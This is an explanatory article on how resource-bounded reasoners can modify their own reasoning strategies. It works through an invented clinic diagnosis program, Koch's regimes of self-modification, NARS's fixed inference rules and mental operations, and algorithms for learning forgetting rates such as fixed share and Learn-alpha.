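# Self-modification of reasoning strategies in resource-bounded reasoners

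## Which parts of a bounded reasoner could change

A bounded reasoner is a system that draws conclusions with limited time, memory and knowledge, and so cannot consider everything relevant to a question. All people and computer programs are bounded reasoners. Most of what a bounded reasoner learns is domain knowledge, or beliefs about its subject matter, such as a doctor's belief that a patient has a fever. But it may also change how it reasons, for instance by discarding old evidence sooner or pursuing a different line of thought first. Such a change is self-modification if it lasts and the system's own operation produced it. Logicians, philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have all studied self-modification, and the systems they describe differ widely in which parts can change.

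In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon asked for an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). The older ideal, as Doyle (1998) describes it in *Bounded Rationality*, requires a reasoner to maximise expected utility, with complete and consistent preferences and probabilities for every possible contingency.

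Even a modest part of that ideal, keeping one's beliefs consistent, can take a great deal of computation. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) imagined testing beliefs for consistency with a computer that checks one line of a truth table (one way of assigning true or false to every belief) in the time light takes to cross a proton. The table for 138 logically independent beliefs has more than 3 × 10^41 lines, and a computer running since the big bang would have checked fewer than 2 × 10^41 of them. This result depends on the truth-table method. Modern solvers can check many much larger sets of beliefs in seconds by skipping most of the table, but no known method is fast for every set.

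### One small program

Suppose a diagnostic program in a small clinic has room for 100 facts and one second per question (the program and its numbers are invented). If the facts are independent, a truth table for them has about 10^30 lines, and a machine that checks a billion lines a second would need some 40 trillion years to check them all. The program instead uses 40 inference rules, each of which gives a conclusion that may follow from certain premises and how strongly it follows. For example, one rule lets the program conclude influenza with strength 0.7 from fever, a cough and an outbreak in town. Trying one rule takes a twentieth of a second, so the program gets through 20 of its 40 rules before time runs out.

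In one second the program can try only half of its 40 rules, so their order determines which ones can affect the answer. The order would hardly matter if the program had time to try them all. Similarly, it needs a policy for deleting facts only because its memory is limited. These limits make the program's accuracy depend on its procedure, and the best procedure depends on things the programmer could not know, such as which diseases reach this clinic in February.

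Thinking about procedure also takes time. Doyle credits the statistician I. J. Good with the idea of "Type 2" rationality, which means making the best decision after taking into account the resources that deliberation uses. If the program uses 0.3 seconds of each question to choose which rules to try, it has time for 14 rules instead of 20, and the choice has to be good enough to make up for the missing six. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* raises a similar objection to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who holds that people reason well with simple rules of thumb. The objection is that a system that keeps checking whether to override a rule of thumb may use up the effort the rule saved.

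This worry applies less to a lasting change. If the program reorders its rules overnight, no patient has to wait, and every later question benefits as long as new patients resemble earlier ones. The program still cannot search for the best order, because 40 rules can be ordered in about 8 × 10^47 ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Pollock found the same problem in planning, where a week with 300 two-way decisions allows roughly 10^90 plans. He advised adopting a plan that is good enough and continuing to make small improvements to it. That is probably also the realistic way for a bounded reasoner to modify itself.

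### Five changes to it

The simplest change is to a belief. When a laboratory result arrives, the program replaces "this patient has influenza" with "this patient does not have influenza". Only its domain knowledge has changed, so given the same facts about another patient, it would reason exactly as before.

A bounded reasoner could also change its forgetting rate, which is how fast stored items or old evidence lose influence or disappear. The program halves the weight of an outbreak report every 30 days, so a report three weeks old keeps about three fifths of its weight. That is too much in a fast-moving epidemic. With a half-life of 7 days, the same report would keep an eighth. To have a good reason for this change, the program needs medical knowledge and a higher-order judgement (a judgement about its own beliefs, reasoning or reliability) that its older reports have been leading it astray.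 That judgement requires self-knowledge, which is information the system holds about its own parts, performance or limits and can use in reasoning. A log of which reports preceded wrong diagnoses would be enough. However, a short half-life throws away evidence about slow diseases such as tuberculosis.

The control strategy is the procedure that determines which premises, rules and tasks receive time and memory next. Suppose the program's best pneumonia rule is 31st in the list, so the program never reaches it. If the program moves respiratory rules to the front for patients with a cough, its answers change even though its facts and rules stay the same.

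Davis and Buchanan (1984), in *Meta-Level Knowledge*, describe "meta-rules" for MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infections. MYCIN normally tried every rule relevant to a goal, because its rules were inexact and each might add evidence. Davis and Buchanan expected the rule base to grow too large for this. With meta-rules, MYCIN first checks which rules are likely to be useful, then shortens or reorders its list. For pelvic abscesses, one meta-rule recommends trying rules that mention the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, before rules that mention gram-positive rods. A meta-rule concerns the usefulness of other rules, not their validity. MYCIN's medical rules belong to the object level, where reasoning concerns the subject matter, while its meta-rules belong to the meta-level, the processes that monitor or direct that reasoning. Following a meta-rule is not self-modification,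 because the strategy stays the same from one patient to the next. To modify its strategy, a program would have to write or revise its own meta-rules.

Adding an inference rule affects which conclusions the program could reach at all, however long it runs, whereas reordering the rules affects only which conclusions it reaches within a second. Suppose the program gains a rule that leads from low blood oxygen and rapid breathing to pneumonia, with strength 0.6. The program would then have 41 rules for the same 20 places.

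The last part that could change is the evaluation criterion, the standard by which one way of reasoning counts as better than another. Suppose the criterion is the share of correct diagnoses, and the acceptance test, the procedure that applies the criterion to a proposed change, is a run on the records of 100 past patients. Version A gets 94 right, with four missed pneumonias and two false alarms. Version B gets 91 right, with one missed pneumonia and eight false alarms, so A is better by this criterion. If the criterion changes so that a missed pneumonia counts as much as ten false alarms, A scores 42 points of error and B scores 18, so B is better. Changing the criterion doesn't immediately alter any diagnosis, but it affects which later modifications the program will keep.

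### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, offers a vocabulary for sorting such cases in people and machines alike. The framework separates three kinds of component. Functional rules, written Φ, constrain how the system operates, and they need not be symbolic: a neural network's weights count. Modification mechanisms, written M, change rules. Evaluation criteria, written N, select or judge the changes. In machine learning the weights are rules, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) is a mechanism, and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) is a criterion. Together they make up the system's organisation, O. Koch then lets both the state x and the organisation develop over time, under the influence of the world W:

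$$(x_{t+1}, O_{t+1}) = F(x_t, O_t, W_t), \qquad O_t = (\Phi_t, M_t, N_t)$$

If only x changes, the system has acted or learned a passing fact, but its organisation has not changed. Self-modification requires the system's own functioning to change O. Koch distinguishes four regimes by the deepest component that changes.

| Regime | What changes | An example from Koch | In the diagnostic program |
|---|---|---|---|
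| 1. Fixed | States and outputs only | An automaton that runs an unalterable table of transitions | A corrected diagnosis |
| 2. Local | A low-level rule | The strength of a learned association in conditioning | A new pneumonia rule |
| 3. Structural | A control rule, or a mechanism that changes rules | A person who switches to a new principle while sorting cards | A new order for trying rules |
| 4. Evaluative | The criterion that selects changes | No uncontroversial case among current AI systems | Ten points for a missed pneumonia |

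The forgetting rate is hard to assign to a regime. If the stored reports are only states, the half-life is a low-level rule that acts on them, and changing it falls under Regime 2. But Koch uses "rule" broadly, and a report of an outbreak constrains the answers for every patient in town, so the reports could count as rules too. The half-life would then be a control rule, and changing it would fall under Regime 3. Koch concedes that neat levels are an idealisation and that real systems may have recurrent or distributed organisation. The regime number probably matters less than the questions behind it: what changed, which mechanism changed it, and by what criterion the change survived.

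A part's regime also depends on the timescale. The reflex that pulls a hand back from heat is fixed over a few seconds, but training over weeks can alter spinal reflexes, so Koch assigns it to Regime 1 only for the short episode. A change in a deeper regime need not have a bigger immediate effect, and one new inference rule could alter more diagnoses this week than any reordering. Depth matters because of later effects. A bad pneumonia rule spoils some diagnoses, but the program may lose its ability to find that rule if its mechanism for revising rules is bad. The fourth regime has a further difficulty, because judging any one change requires a standard that stays fixed in the meantime.

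Koch offers a classification and reports no experiment, but does propose a way to tell a local change from a structural one. After a local change, the system should have learned something new while still learning in about the same way, whereas a structural change should alter its whole pattern of learning across several tasks. For the clinic, that would mean watching how the program learns three or four unfamiliar diseases, since either kind of change could explain better results on influenza alone.

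### Blind and reflexive change

Koch calls a modification reflexive if the system uses a representation of the thing changed, or of the mechanism that changes it, to help select or carry out the change, and blind if it does not. This distinction is separate from how deep the change goes, and either kind can occur in any regime.

Suppose the program moves a rule up one place whenever that rule leads to a confirmed diagnosis. After some months the control strategy is very different, but the change is structural and blind because nothing in the program describes the strategy or its faults. Now suppose the program keeps a table of how often each rule got a turn and how often its conclusions held up. If it finds that rule 31 is accurate but seldom reached, and moves the rule for that reason, the change is reflexive. If someone falsifies the table and the program still makes the same changes, it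 was not using the table.

The requirement that a self-representation affect the system it represents is older than Koch. Maes (1987), in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, defines a reflective system as one that contains structures representing itself and causally connected to what they represent. In her example, a program controls a robot arm and stores its position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective system has the same two-way link with itself. In languages such as 3-LISP, this link takes almost no extra machinery, because the system's description of its own interpreter (the program that executes its code) also runs the system. That description must therefore be both efficient to run and convenient to reason about, and these aims often conflict.

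Maes defines a reflective system as one that always has an accurate representation of the aspects of itself that it represents. Koch allows self-representations to be partial, compressed or wrong. Both can be right, because they fit different kinds of self-knowledge. The half-life of 7 days is a number that the forgetting routine reads, so the program's record of it cannot be mistaken. The accuracy of rule 31, however, is an estimate from cases. If patients with severe pneumonia go straight to hospital and their results never come back, the estimate is wrong, and no feature of the programming language can correct it.

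Davis and Buchanan describe a mixed case in TEIRESIAS, the program through which experts added rules to MYCIN. TEIRESIAS built statistical summaries of what its existing rules typically contained and recomputed them after each addition. In one example, recast from medicine to investment, an expert enters a rule that mentions a client's tax bracket and attention to the market. TEIRESIAS reports that most such rules also mention the client's experience, and offers to write the missing clause. The case is mixed because the program uses a representation of its own rules to help shape a new one, but the expert starts the process and approves the result.

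### Access from inside and from outside

An engineer can open the clinic program's files, read the half-life and change it, even if the program itself contains no instruction for inspecting the number, let alone altering it. Koch therefore distinguishes what the system can represent about itself, what it can change in itself, what an outsider can inspect, and what an outsider can change.

The distinction is easy to lose with language models. Their developers can read and edit every weight, but a model ordinarily changes none of them while answering a question. The prompt alters the model's temporary internal activity, which by itself is a change of state. Researchers may be able to decode some quantity from that activity, but this does not establish that the model uses the quantity to regulate itself. People can often describe their goals and strategies, though not always correctly, but have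 almost no access to the operations by which they recognise a face. Koch suggests, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that humans and some artificial systems may have opposite blind spots.

### Where the system ends

All these verdicts depend on the system boundary, the choice of what counts as part of the system. Standard neural-network training shows how much. At each step the optimiser computes

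$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss function and η for the size of the step. Draw the boundary around the network alone, and an outside process has modified it. Draw the boundary around the network together with its running optimiser, and the larger system modifies itself, blindly and in Regime 2. The arithmetic is identical in both descriptions.

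This could make self-modification trivial, since anything that gets modified is part of a self-modifying system if the boundary is wide enough. If a technician shortens the half-life every autumn, for example, then the clinic, including the technician, modifies itself. Koch answers that widening the boundary changes the object under discussion and gives the original program no new ability. An analysis therefore has to state its boundary and keep to it.

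Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that a system's boundary, whether it is the source of its own actions, whether it has goals and whether it adapts all depend on a frame of reference that an observer chooses. For example, the boundary of a learning system built on a neural network could enclose every layer and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers. A fixed table from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires a new table. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

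The objection has some force when applied to agency, particularly because Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and argue philosophically, without a formal proof. It has less force against self-modification, because once the boundary and timescale are stated, there is a fact about whether the optimiser lies inside the boundary and whether the weights changed. The purpose of the inquiry usually settles the boundary too. For example, a clinic that wants to know what its program might do over an unattended weekend should leave the technician outside the boundary.

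The same choice determines the fixed core, the part of a reasoner that its own operation cannot change. If an overnight script on the clinic's computer adjusts the half-life, the half-life is in the fixed core when the reasoner is taken to be the program alone, but not when the script is counted as part of it. The routine that matches premises to facts and the clock that stops each question after one second are in the core either way.

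## NARS, a reasoner that directs its attention but cannot edit its inference rules

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, is a general-purpose reasoning program that the computer scientist Pei Wang has been developing since the 1990s. NARS can acquire beliefs, shift its attention and build new skills, but it cannot change its inference rules. Wang defends this limit by arguing that a system short of time and knowledge cannot be sure that a radical change to itself is an improvement and lacks the resources to find out.

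### Insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, explain what working under these limits involves. The system has constant processing speed and storage. New problems can arrive at any moment, and an answer may lose value while the system is still working on it. The system must also accept input with any content, as long as it can recognise the format.

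*A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) explains why these demands rule out the usual way of programming a computer. If problems are often new, the system has no ready-made algorithm for them and no training data from which to learn one. An algorithm also takes a fixed time on a given problem, however urgent it is. NARS instead builds a solution from small inference steps, each taking a short and roughly constant time, and it can stop after any step with the best answer so far. It is "non-axiomatic" because new evidence can overturn any of its beliefs.

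### How NARS measures evidence

NARS represents knowledge in a formal language called Narsese. A basic statement such as "robin → bird" means that a robin is a kind of bird. Every belief has a truth value made of two numbers, a frequency f and a confidence c. If w⁺ is the amount of favourable evidence and w the total amount, then

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

Suppose 9 of 10 patients with a fever and a cough turned out to have influenza. The frequency is 0.9, and the confidence is 10/11 (about 0.91) when k = 1 and 10/20 (0.5) when k = 10.

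The constant k is an amount of future evidence, and c is the share of the total that the current evidence will make up once that amount has arrived. If k is 1, one more patient could move the frequency to 0.82 or 0.91. If k is 10, ten more could move it anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. The width of the range is 1 − c in both cases. A reasoner with a large k therefore has low confidence, since it allows for more evidence that could change the frequency.

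This affects what the reasoner does. NARS can combine the two numbers into an "expectation", an estimate of the future frequency:

$$e = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5$$

For the influenza belief, e is 0.86 when k = 1 and 0.70 when k = 10. If a reasoner acts only when e is at least 0.8, one with k = 1 treats the next such patient for influenza and one with k = 10 waits. At the same frequency, the reasoner with k = 10 would need 27 favourable cases out of 30 to act. *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) describes OpenNARS for Applications, a version for practical use in which k is 1 and the threshold for action is set before the run.

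Wang calls k a "personality parameter". *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) suggests a reason in its general discussion of the program's settings. No setting is best because the future is unknown, but many are reasonable and each suits some situations. A small k helps when delay is harmful, while a large k helps when the first few cases are misleading. The designer or user therefore sets k in advance, choosing a bolder or more cautious system. Changing k during a run would also change the meaning of stored beliefs, since a confidence of 0.91 represents 10 units of evidence when k = 1 but about 100 when k = 10.

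When two beliefs about the same statement rest on separate evidence, the revision rule adds the evidence together. If only 1 of the next 10 patients has influenza, the combined frequency falls to 0.5, but the confidence rises to 0.95 because it depends on the amount of evidence, whether or not that evidence agrees.

Other rules derive new statements, and each has its own formula for the strength of the conclusion. Deduction takes "robin → bird" and "bird → animal", each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, and yields "robin → animal" with confidence 0.81. Induction, which generalises from cases, gives weaker conclusions. A single inductive step cannot give a confidence above 1/(1 + k), which is 0.5 when k = 1 and about 0.09 when k = 10.

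### The inference cycle

Memory in NARS consists of concepts, and each concept holds the beliefs and tasks that mention a particular term. A task is a new piece of information to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. NARS keeps these items in "bags", containers of fixed capacity in which every item has a priority.

In each cycle, NARS draws a concept from memory, then a task from that concept, then a belief. Each draw is probabilistic and favors items with higher priority. The task and the belief together determine which inference rules apply, so NARS doesn't have to search through its rules. If the task is the question "is a robin an animal?" and the belief is "robin → bird", NARS derives a new question, "is a bird an animal?". It then adjusts the priorities of the three items it used, files the new task under the relevant concepts, and reports any answer that is better than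 its previous best.

By default, an item with priority 0.8 gets about four times as many turns as one with priority 0.2. The clinic program in the previous section always tried its rules in order and never reached the good pneumonia rule, which was 31st. In NARS, a low-priority belief still gets an occasional turn, and its priority goes up if it proves useful.

In the 2020 design, NARS also lowers a task's priority as it makes progress on the task. It multiplies the priority by 1 − h, where h measures how far it has achieved the task. For a simple yes-or-no question, h is the confidence of the best answer. If a question has priority 0.8 and NARS finds an answer with confidence 0.91, the priority drops to about 0.07. With k = 10, the same evidence gives a confidence of 0.5, and the priority drops only to 0.4. So the more cautious reasoner, with the larger k, also keeps working on the question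 for longer.

### What governs forgetting

Temple University's *Memory and Control*, a short guide to NARS, distinguishes relative from absolute forgetting. In relative forgetting, an item loses priority and is selected for processing less often. In absolute forgetting, NARS deletes the item with the lowest priority when a new item arrives at a full bag.

The 2020 design gives each item a durability d as well as a priority p. Over a set period, p falls to p × d. If an item had durability 0.5, its priority would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, then to 0.2, and so on until it reached a floor that depends on a third number, the item's quality. Updating every item in every cycle would take too long, so NARS updates an item only when returning it to its bag after use. The designers accept this "lazy forgetting" as a rough approximation.

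| Quantity | What it does | Does experience change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Sets an item's share of turns and its risk of deletion | Yes, through use, relevance and progress on tasks |
| Durability | Sets how slowly priority decays | Yes, for example when the same item arrives again |
| Quality | Sets the floor for the item's priority | For some items, such as a link to a belief that proves useful |
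| Decay period | Sets how many cycles one full step of decay takes | The design allows adjustment during a run |
| Floor factor | Converts quality into the floor | No, the configuration sets it |
| Capacity of a bag | Sets how many items can stay | Normally not |

The decay period is the closest thing in this design to a forgetting rate for a whole bag. NARS can change it to stop priorities from bunching near the top or the bottom, but this adjustment doesn't depend on whether NARS has deleted something it later needed.

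This kind of forgetting also does not weaken old evidence within the beliefs that remain. By default, a patient from ten years ago counts as much towards the influenza belief as one from yesterday, whereas the clinic program halved the weight of its outbreak reports every 30 days. Hammer's version discounts confidence when it relates events far apart in time, but the discount rate is another setting chosen in advance.

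### Operations on its own thinking

All the adjustments described so far are automatic. NARS also has "mental operations", which it can carry out as a result of its own reasoning. An operation in NARS is an event the system can bring about by running code. Most operations act on the outside world, for instance by opening a door, but mental operations act on the system's own beliefs, tasks and priorities. Wang and colleagues described three groups of mental operations in 2018.

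One operation lets NARS doubt a belief by lowering its confidence. In the influenza example, the frequency among new patients fell from 0.9 to 0.1, which probably means the outbreak is over, yet pooling the evidence raised the confidence to 0.95. If NARS cut the confidence to 0.5, the 20 old cases would count as one case (with k = 1), and the next few patients would soon outweigh them. This operation requires a higher-order judgement that the old evidence should no longer carry as much weight. It may also be the hardest operation to define. The 2020 design lists "doubt" among proposals with unresolved problems, because a drop in confidence of this kind is not revision, forgetting or a discount for elapsed time.

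Another operation activates a concept. Normally a concept gains priority when a new task arrives in it, but this operation lets NARS turn its attention to a concept such as tuberculosis when nobody has asked about it. The third group of operations generates a task of a different type from the original. Ordinary inference derives questions from questions and goals from goals, but with a mental operation the judgement "it is cold" can lead to the goal "close the window".

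To use these operations well, NARS needs information about its own activity, which it gets from "internal experience", a stream of input that it processes in much the same way as input from outside. Each cycle leaves a trace of which concept NARS selected and which task came from which, so the system can later answer questions about where a conclusion came from. The 2020 design adds four overall measures, including how well the current situation meets the system's goals and how overloaded the system is. When one of these measures is very high or very low, the program adds a statement about it to the internal experience, where the ordinary inference rules can use it.

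NARS organizes knowledge about itself around a special term, SELF. At first the concept SELF contains only the built-in operations, and it grows as NARS learns what those operations achieve and how NARS itself relates to other things. "I opened the door" and "John opened the door" have the same form in Narsese, with only the subject changed, so NARS can reason by analogy from what worked for John to what might work for itself.

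This self-knowledge is partial and can be wrong. Most of what happens in the program never enters its internal experience, and what does enter may get too little attention to have any effect. NARS therefore lacks the guaranteed accuracy that Maes required of a reflective system.

In an example of internal experience from OpenNARS, the open-source implementation, the system has the goal of not getting hurt and a belief that running away from a nearby wolf will prevent harm. When it learns that a wolf is close, it executes the operation "run", then receives the input that it did not get hurt. An operator that measures satisfaction then produces the statement "I am satisfied", with frequency 0.65 and confidence 0.90. When asked how it can be satisfied, the system answers that running away when a wolf is close makes it satisfied, with frequency 0.59 and confidence 0.40.

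With k = 1, a confidence of 0.40 corresponds to two thirds of one unit of evidence, and the expectation is 0.54. These low values are about right for one episode, particularly because the system treats the order of events as evidence of cause. The example shows that NARS can form a belief about its own state and what causes it. But the experimenters supplied the belief about running away, and one short demonstration is not enough to tell whether such beliefs improve the system's reasoning over time.

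### New skills from old operations

NARS can also combine operations into larger ones. Wang's *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning* lists sequences, parallel operations, conditional operations and repetitions. A robot that often picks up a key, walks to a door and unlocks it could store the three operations as one. Temple University's *NARS as an AGI* notes that the system can then execute the combined operation without much reasoning between steps, so it doesn't have to plan the same actions each time.

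Wang calls this self-programming. A group of Narsese statements works as a program that the inference engine runs. The new program is still a set of beliefs about which operations lead to which results, so NARS can revise it when it fails.

Such beliefs can also involve mental operations. If NARS learns that activating the concept "outbreak" before it considers a cough tends to produce an answer sooner, it could store this as an implication and act on it from then on. In Koch's terms, this would be a structural and reflexive self-modification of its control strategy. Wang and colleagues say that NARS must learn when to use its mental operations, just as it learns to use external ones, but they do not measure how much this learning helps.

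### What stays fixed

According to the 2018 paper, NARS cannot change the grammar of Narsese, its inference rules, the basic routines of memory and control, or the set of mental operators. All of these are in the program code, whereas everything NARS can learn is in Narsese. Wang and colleagues cite Douglas Hofstadter's view that an inviolate level lies beneath every tangled hierarchy. The functions that calculate priorities are also fixed, although NARS may adjust some of their parameters.

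NARS could edit a rule like the clinic program's influenza rule, because it would store the rule as a belief. The belief would be an implication with a truth value, which the system could learn, weaken or delete. NARS cannot change the more general rules for deduction, induction and revision. A NARS in the clinic could therefore acquire every kind of medical rule that experts wrote for MYCIN, but could not decide that induction deserves more confidence than its formula allows.

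Whether the core stays fixed also depends on which tools NARS has. NARS can use external software, and in principle it can learn to write programs in other languages. If someone connected it to an editor with access to its own source files, its logic would not prevent it from rewriting the inference engine. Wang accepts that a system could program itself by modifying its source code, but says this is often not the most reliable, feasible or efficient way to do it.

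Recent work has relaxed this limit only slightly. In a talk listed on the page for Temple University's *NARS Workshop* (2025), Wang describes self-control as treating specific steps of the working cycle as deliberate operations, guided by internal experience. This gives NARS more control over when a step runs but leaves the step's code unchanged. The 2020 design already included plans for some of this control.

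Other projects use the existing logic for new purposes. Johansson (2025) argues, so far without empirical validation, that NARS can derive relations between things that nobody trained it to relate. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) runs OpenNARS for Applications to check whether Narsese programs give the intended answers. *DriftScript* (2026) presents a programming language for NARS agents. It divides the logic into nine levels and leaves out the ninth, which covers self-monitoring and introspection. None of these projects lets a running NARS edit its inference rules.

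### Does uncertainty justify a ban?

Wang and colleagues criticize proposals for more thorough self-modification, including the Gödel machine, a design that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. They say such proposals usually assume that a system can be sure a modification will improve its performance, and that it has the resources for the deliberation this takes. They consider both assumptions unrealistic.

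This is a good objection to a system that requires certainty, but it doesn't show that a system should never change its inference rules. If uncertainty were enough to forbid a change, NARS couldn't learn either, because it makes all its other changes without certainty. It revises beliefs, deletes memories and drops goals on evidence that may mislead it. Wang and colleagues also let it make self-control decisions, though they say it cannot guarantee that those decisions are correct.

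The designers of NARS are in the same position, since they are also bounded reasoners and change its core without knowing that each change is an improvement. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the priority functions had no optimal form and remained open to revision as theory and testing suggested. The designers' advantages over NARS, such as knowing the whole design and being able to restore an old version, are reasons to trust them more than the program, although a program could also have a backup.

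A better argument is that testing a new rule takes time and data, though how much depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the clinic program answers 80% of questions correctly and tries out a new inference rule. To distinguish 80% from 82% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it would have to run each version on about 6,000 questions. At one second per question, that takes more than three hours, and the clinic would need 6,000 cases with known answers. Distinguishing 80% from 95% would take fewer than 80 questions per version, so the program's 100 past records would be enough, and the test would take under three minutes. A bounded reasoner therefore often has the time and data to find out whether a change is very good or very bad, but usually not whether it is slightly good.

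NARS makes such tests harder in one way, because a rule's value may become clear only after many steps and in combination with beliefs that keep changing. However, the 2020 design recommends a single-threaded implementation so that developers can repeat a run exactly from the same starting memory and recorded experience. A copy of the system could replay its past in the same way with a modified rule. This would take time from other tasks, and the past might be a poor guide to the future, but ordinary learning has the same limitations.

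Researchers have begun to change the fixed level of NARS by trial and error. At the 2025 workshop, Christian Hahm, a doctoral student at Temple University, presented evolutionary algorithms that vary both the learned contents of NARS and its meta-level parameters and keep the versions that perform well. According to the talk's abstract, NARS evolved to control robots better on certain tasks. In related work, *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals* (Hahm, 2025) tested NARS without learning as one of several kinds of mind. The experimenters run the algorithm from outside and supply the computing resources for the trials, so no individual NARS modifies itself here. The method compares settings by their scores, so it doesn't need a proof that a new setting is better.

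Wang's conclusion is most plausible for the revision rule. If NARS adopted a faulty version that ignored unfavourable evidence, it would also ignore evidence that the new version was faulty, and its confidence in the change could only grow. A bad priority function is less dangerous because NARS could still recognise the function's failures when it happened to examine them. Both changes have uncertain outcomes, but they differ in whether NARS can still detect and undo a mistake. This supports keeping the revision rule fixed or under outside control, while allowing cautious trials elsewhere.

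## Learning how fast to forget

Forgetting saves memory and can also make a reasoner more accurate, because old evidence may describe a world that has since changed. By default, NARS does not discount the old evidence behind its beliefs, while the clinic program discounts it at a rate its programmer chose. A reasoner can also learn how fast to forget, which mainly requires a record of how accurate predictions have been at different rates.

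### Forgetting too slowly or too quickly

Suppose that 90% of the clinic's patients with a fever and a cough have influenza during an outbreak, and that the share drops to 30% when the outbreak ends. The program estimates this share with an average that discounts older patients by a factor g per step. The latest patient has weight 1, the one before has weight g, the one before that has weight g², and so on. Over a long run, this is the same as keeping a single number and updating it after each patient:

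$$\hat p_t = g\,\hat p_{t-1} + (1-g)\,x_t$$

Here x is 1 if the patient has influenza and 0 otherwise.

If the estimate is 0.9 when the outbreak ends, its expected value n patients later is 0.3 + 0.6gⁿ. After 20 patients, that is about 0.37 with g = 0.9 and 0.79 with g = 0.99. If a program forgot nothing and had seen 200 patients by the end of the outbreak, its estimate would still be about 0.85. That estimate would take 400 patients after the outbreak to fall to 0.5, compared with 11 for a program with g = 0.9.

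The disadvantage of forgetting quickly is noise. With g = 0.9, a few unusual patients in a row can move the estimate a long way, even if nothing in the town has changed. When the true share is p, the long-run standard deviation of the estimate is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)\,\frac{1-g}{1+g}}$$

For p = 0.3 this is about 0.10 with g = 0.9 and 0.03 with g = 0.99. The faster program varies as much as a plain average of 19 patients, and the slower one as much as an average of 199.

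The better rate therefore depends on how often the world changes. While the slower program catches up after the outbreak, its squared errors add up to about 16 more than the faster program's. Once both have caught up, the slower program's squared error is about 0.01 lower per patient, so it needs roughly 1,600 patients at the new level to make up the difference. The programmer can't know in advance whether the next change will come after 100 patients or 10,000.

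### Learning the rate from track records

In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) studied a reasoner that combines the predictions of n "experts" when the best expert changes over time. An expert can be any source of predictions, such as a person, a rule or another program. The reasoner gives each expert a weight and predicts with the weighted mixture.

Their fixed-share algorithm updates the weights in two steps after each outcome. It first multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−L), where L is the expert's loss (a measure of how bad its prediction was). Each expert then gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the algorithm divides equally among the others. Monteleoni and Jaakkola, in *Online Learning of Non-stationary Sequences*, write the whole update as

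$$p_t(i) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{t-1}(j)\,e^{-L(j,\,t-1)}\,P(i\mid j;\alpha)$$

where P(i | j; α) is 1 − α if i and j are the same expert and α/(n − 1) if they are different, and Z makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose one expert always gives influenza a probability of 0.9 and another always gives it 0.3. If an expert's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, each influenza patient multiplies the odds in favour of the first expert by 3, and each patient without influenza divides them by 7. After 100 patients, 90 of them with influenza, the odds without any sharing are more than 10^34 to 1. When the outbreak ends, they take about 77 more patients to return to even. With α = 0.01, the second expert's weight never drops below 0.01, so the odds never exceed 99 to 1 and return to even after about five patients.

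The switching rate α thus acts as a forgetting rate, because it limits how much an expert's old successes can count. If the best expert changes with probability α at each step, fixed share is the correct Bayesian calculation, so giving old evidence less weight is the right inference.

Herbster and Warmuth compared their reasoner with one that knows the whole sequence in advance, cuts it into k + 1 segments and uses the best expert for each. They proved that, for a sequence of length ℓ, their reasoner's extra loss is at most of the order of k log n + k log(ℓ/k). With n = 10 experts, ℓ = 1,000 predictions and k = 5 changes of expert, this expression is about 38, leaving aside constants. The algorithm needs only one weight per expert and constant time per weight at each step.

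To do this well, however, the reasoner needs a suitable α. Monteleoni and Jaakkola showed how much a poor choice can cost. Let α\* be the rate that would have been best in hindsight, after T predictions. The extra loss from using α instead, called the regret, is at most

$$(T-1)\,D(\alpha^*\,\|\,\alpha), \qquad D(a\,\|\,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Over 1,000 predictions, a reasoner could lose up to 71 by using a rate of 0.1 when 0.01 would have been best, and up to 144 by using 0.01 when 0.1 would have been best. On some sequences the loss grows in proportion to the number of predictions, so it would keep growing for as long as the reasoner used the wrong rate.

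Their remedy is an algorithm called Learn-α, which runs m copies of fixed share side by side, each with a different switching rate. A top level treats the copies as experts. It gives each a starting weight of 1/m and then updates the weights by performance:

$$p^{\mathrm{top}}_t(j) \propto p^{\mathrm{top}}_{t-1}(j)\,e^{-L_j(t-1)}$$

where L with subscript j is the loss of copy j. The final prediction is a mixture of the copies' predictions. Compared with the best single rate in hindsight, the regret is at most

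$$\log m + (T-1)\min_{j} D(\alpha^*\,\|\,\alpha_j)$$

Adding copies makes it more likely that one of them has nearly the right rate, but it also makes the best copy harder to find. Monteleoni and Jaakkola calculated that the best number of copies for T predictions is about √(2T), with the rates packed more densely near 0 and 1. The regret is then about ½ log T plus a constant. For 1,000 predictions, that means 45 copies and a regret of at most about 4.3, compared with the 71 or 144 that a bad guess could lead to.

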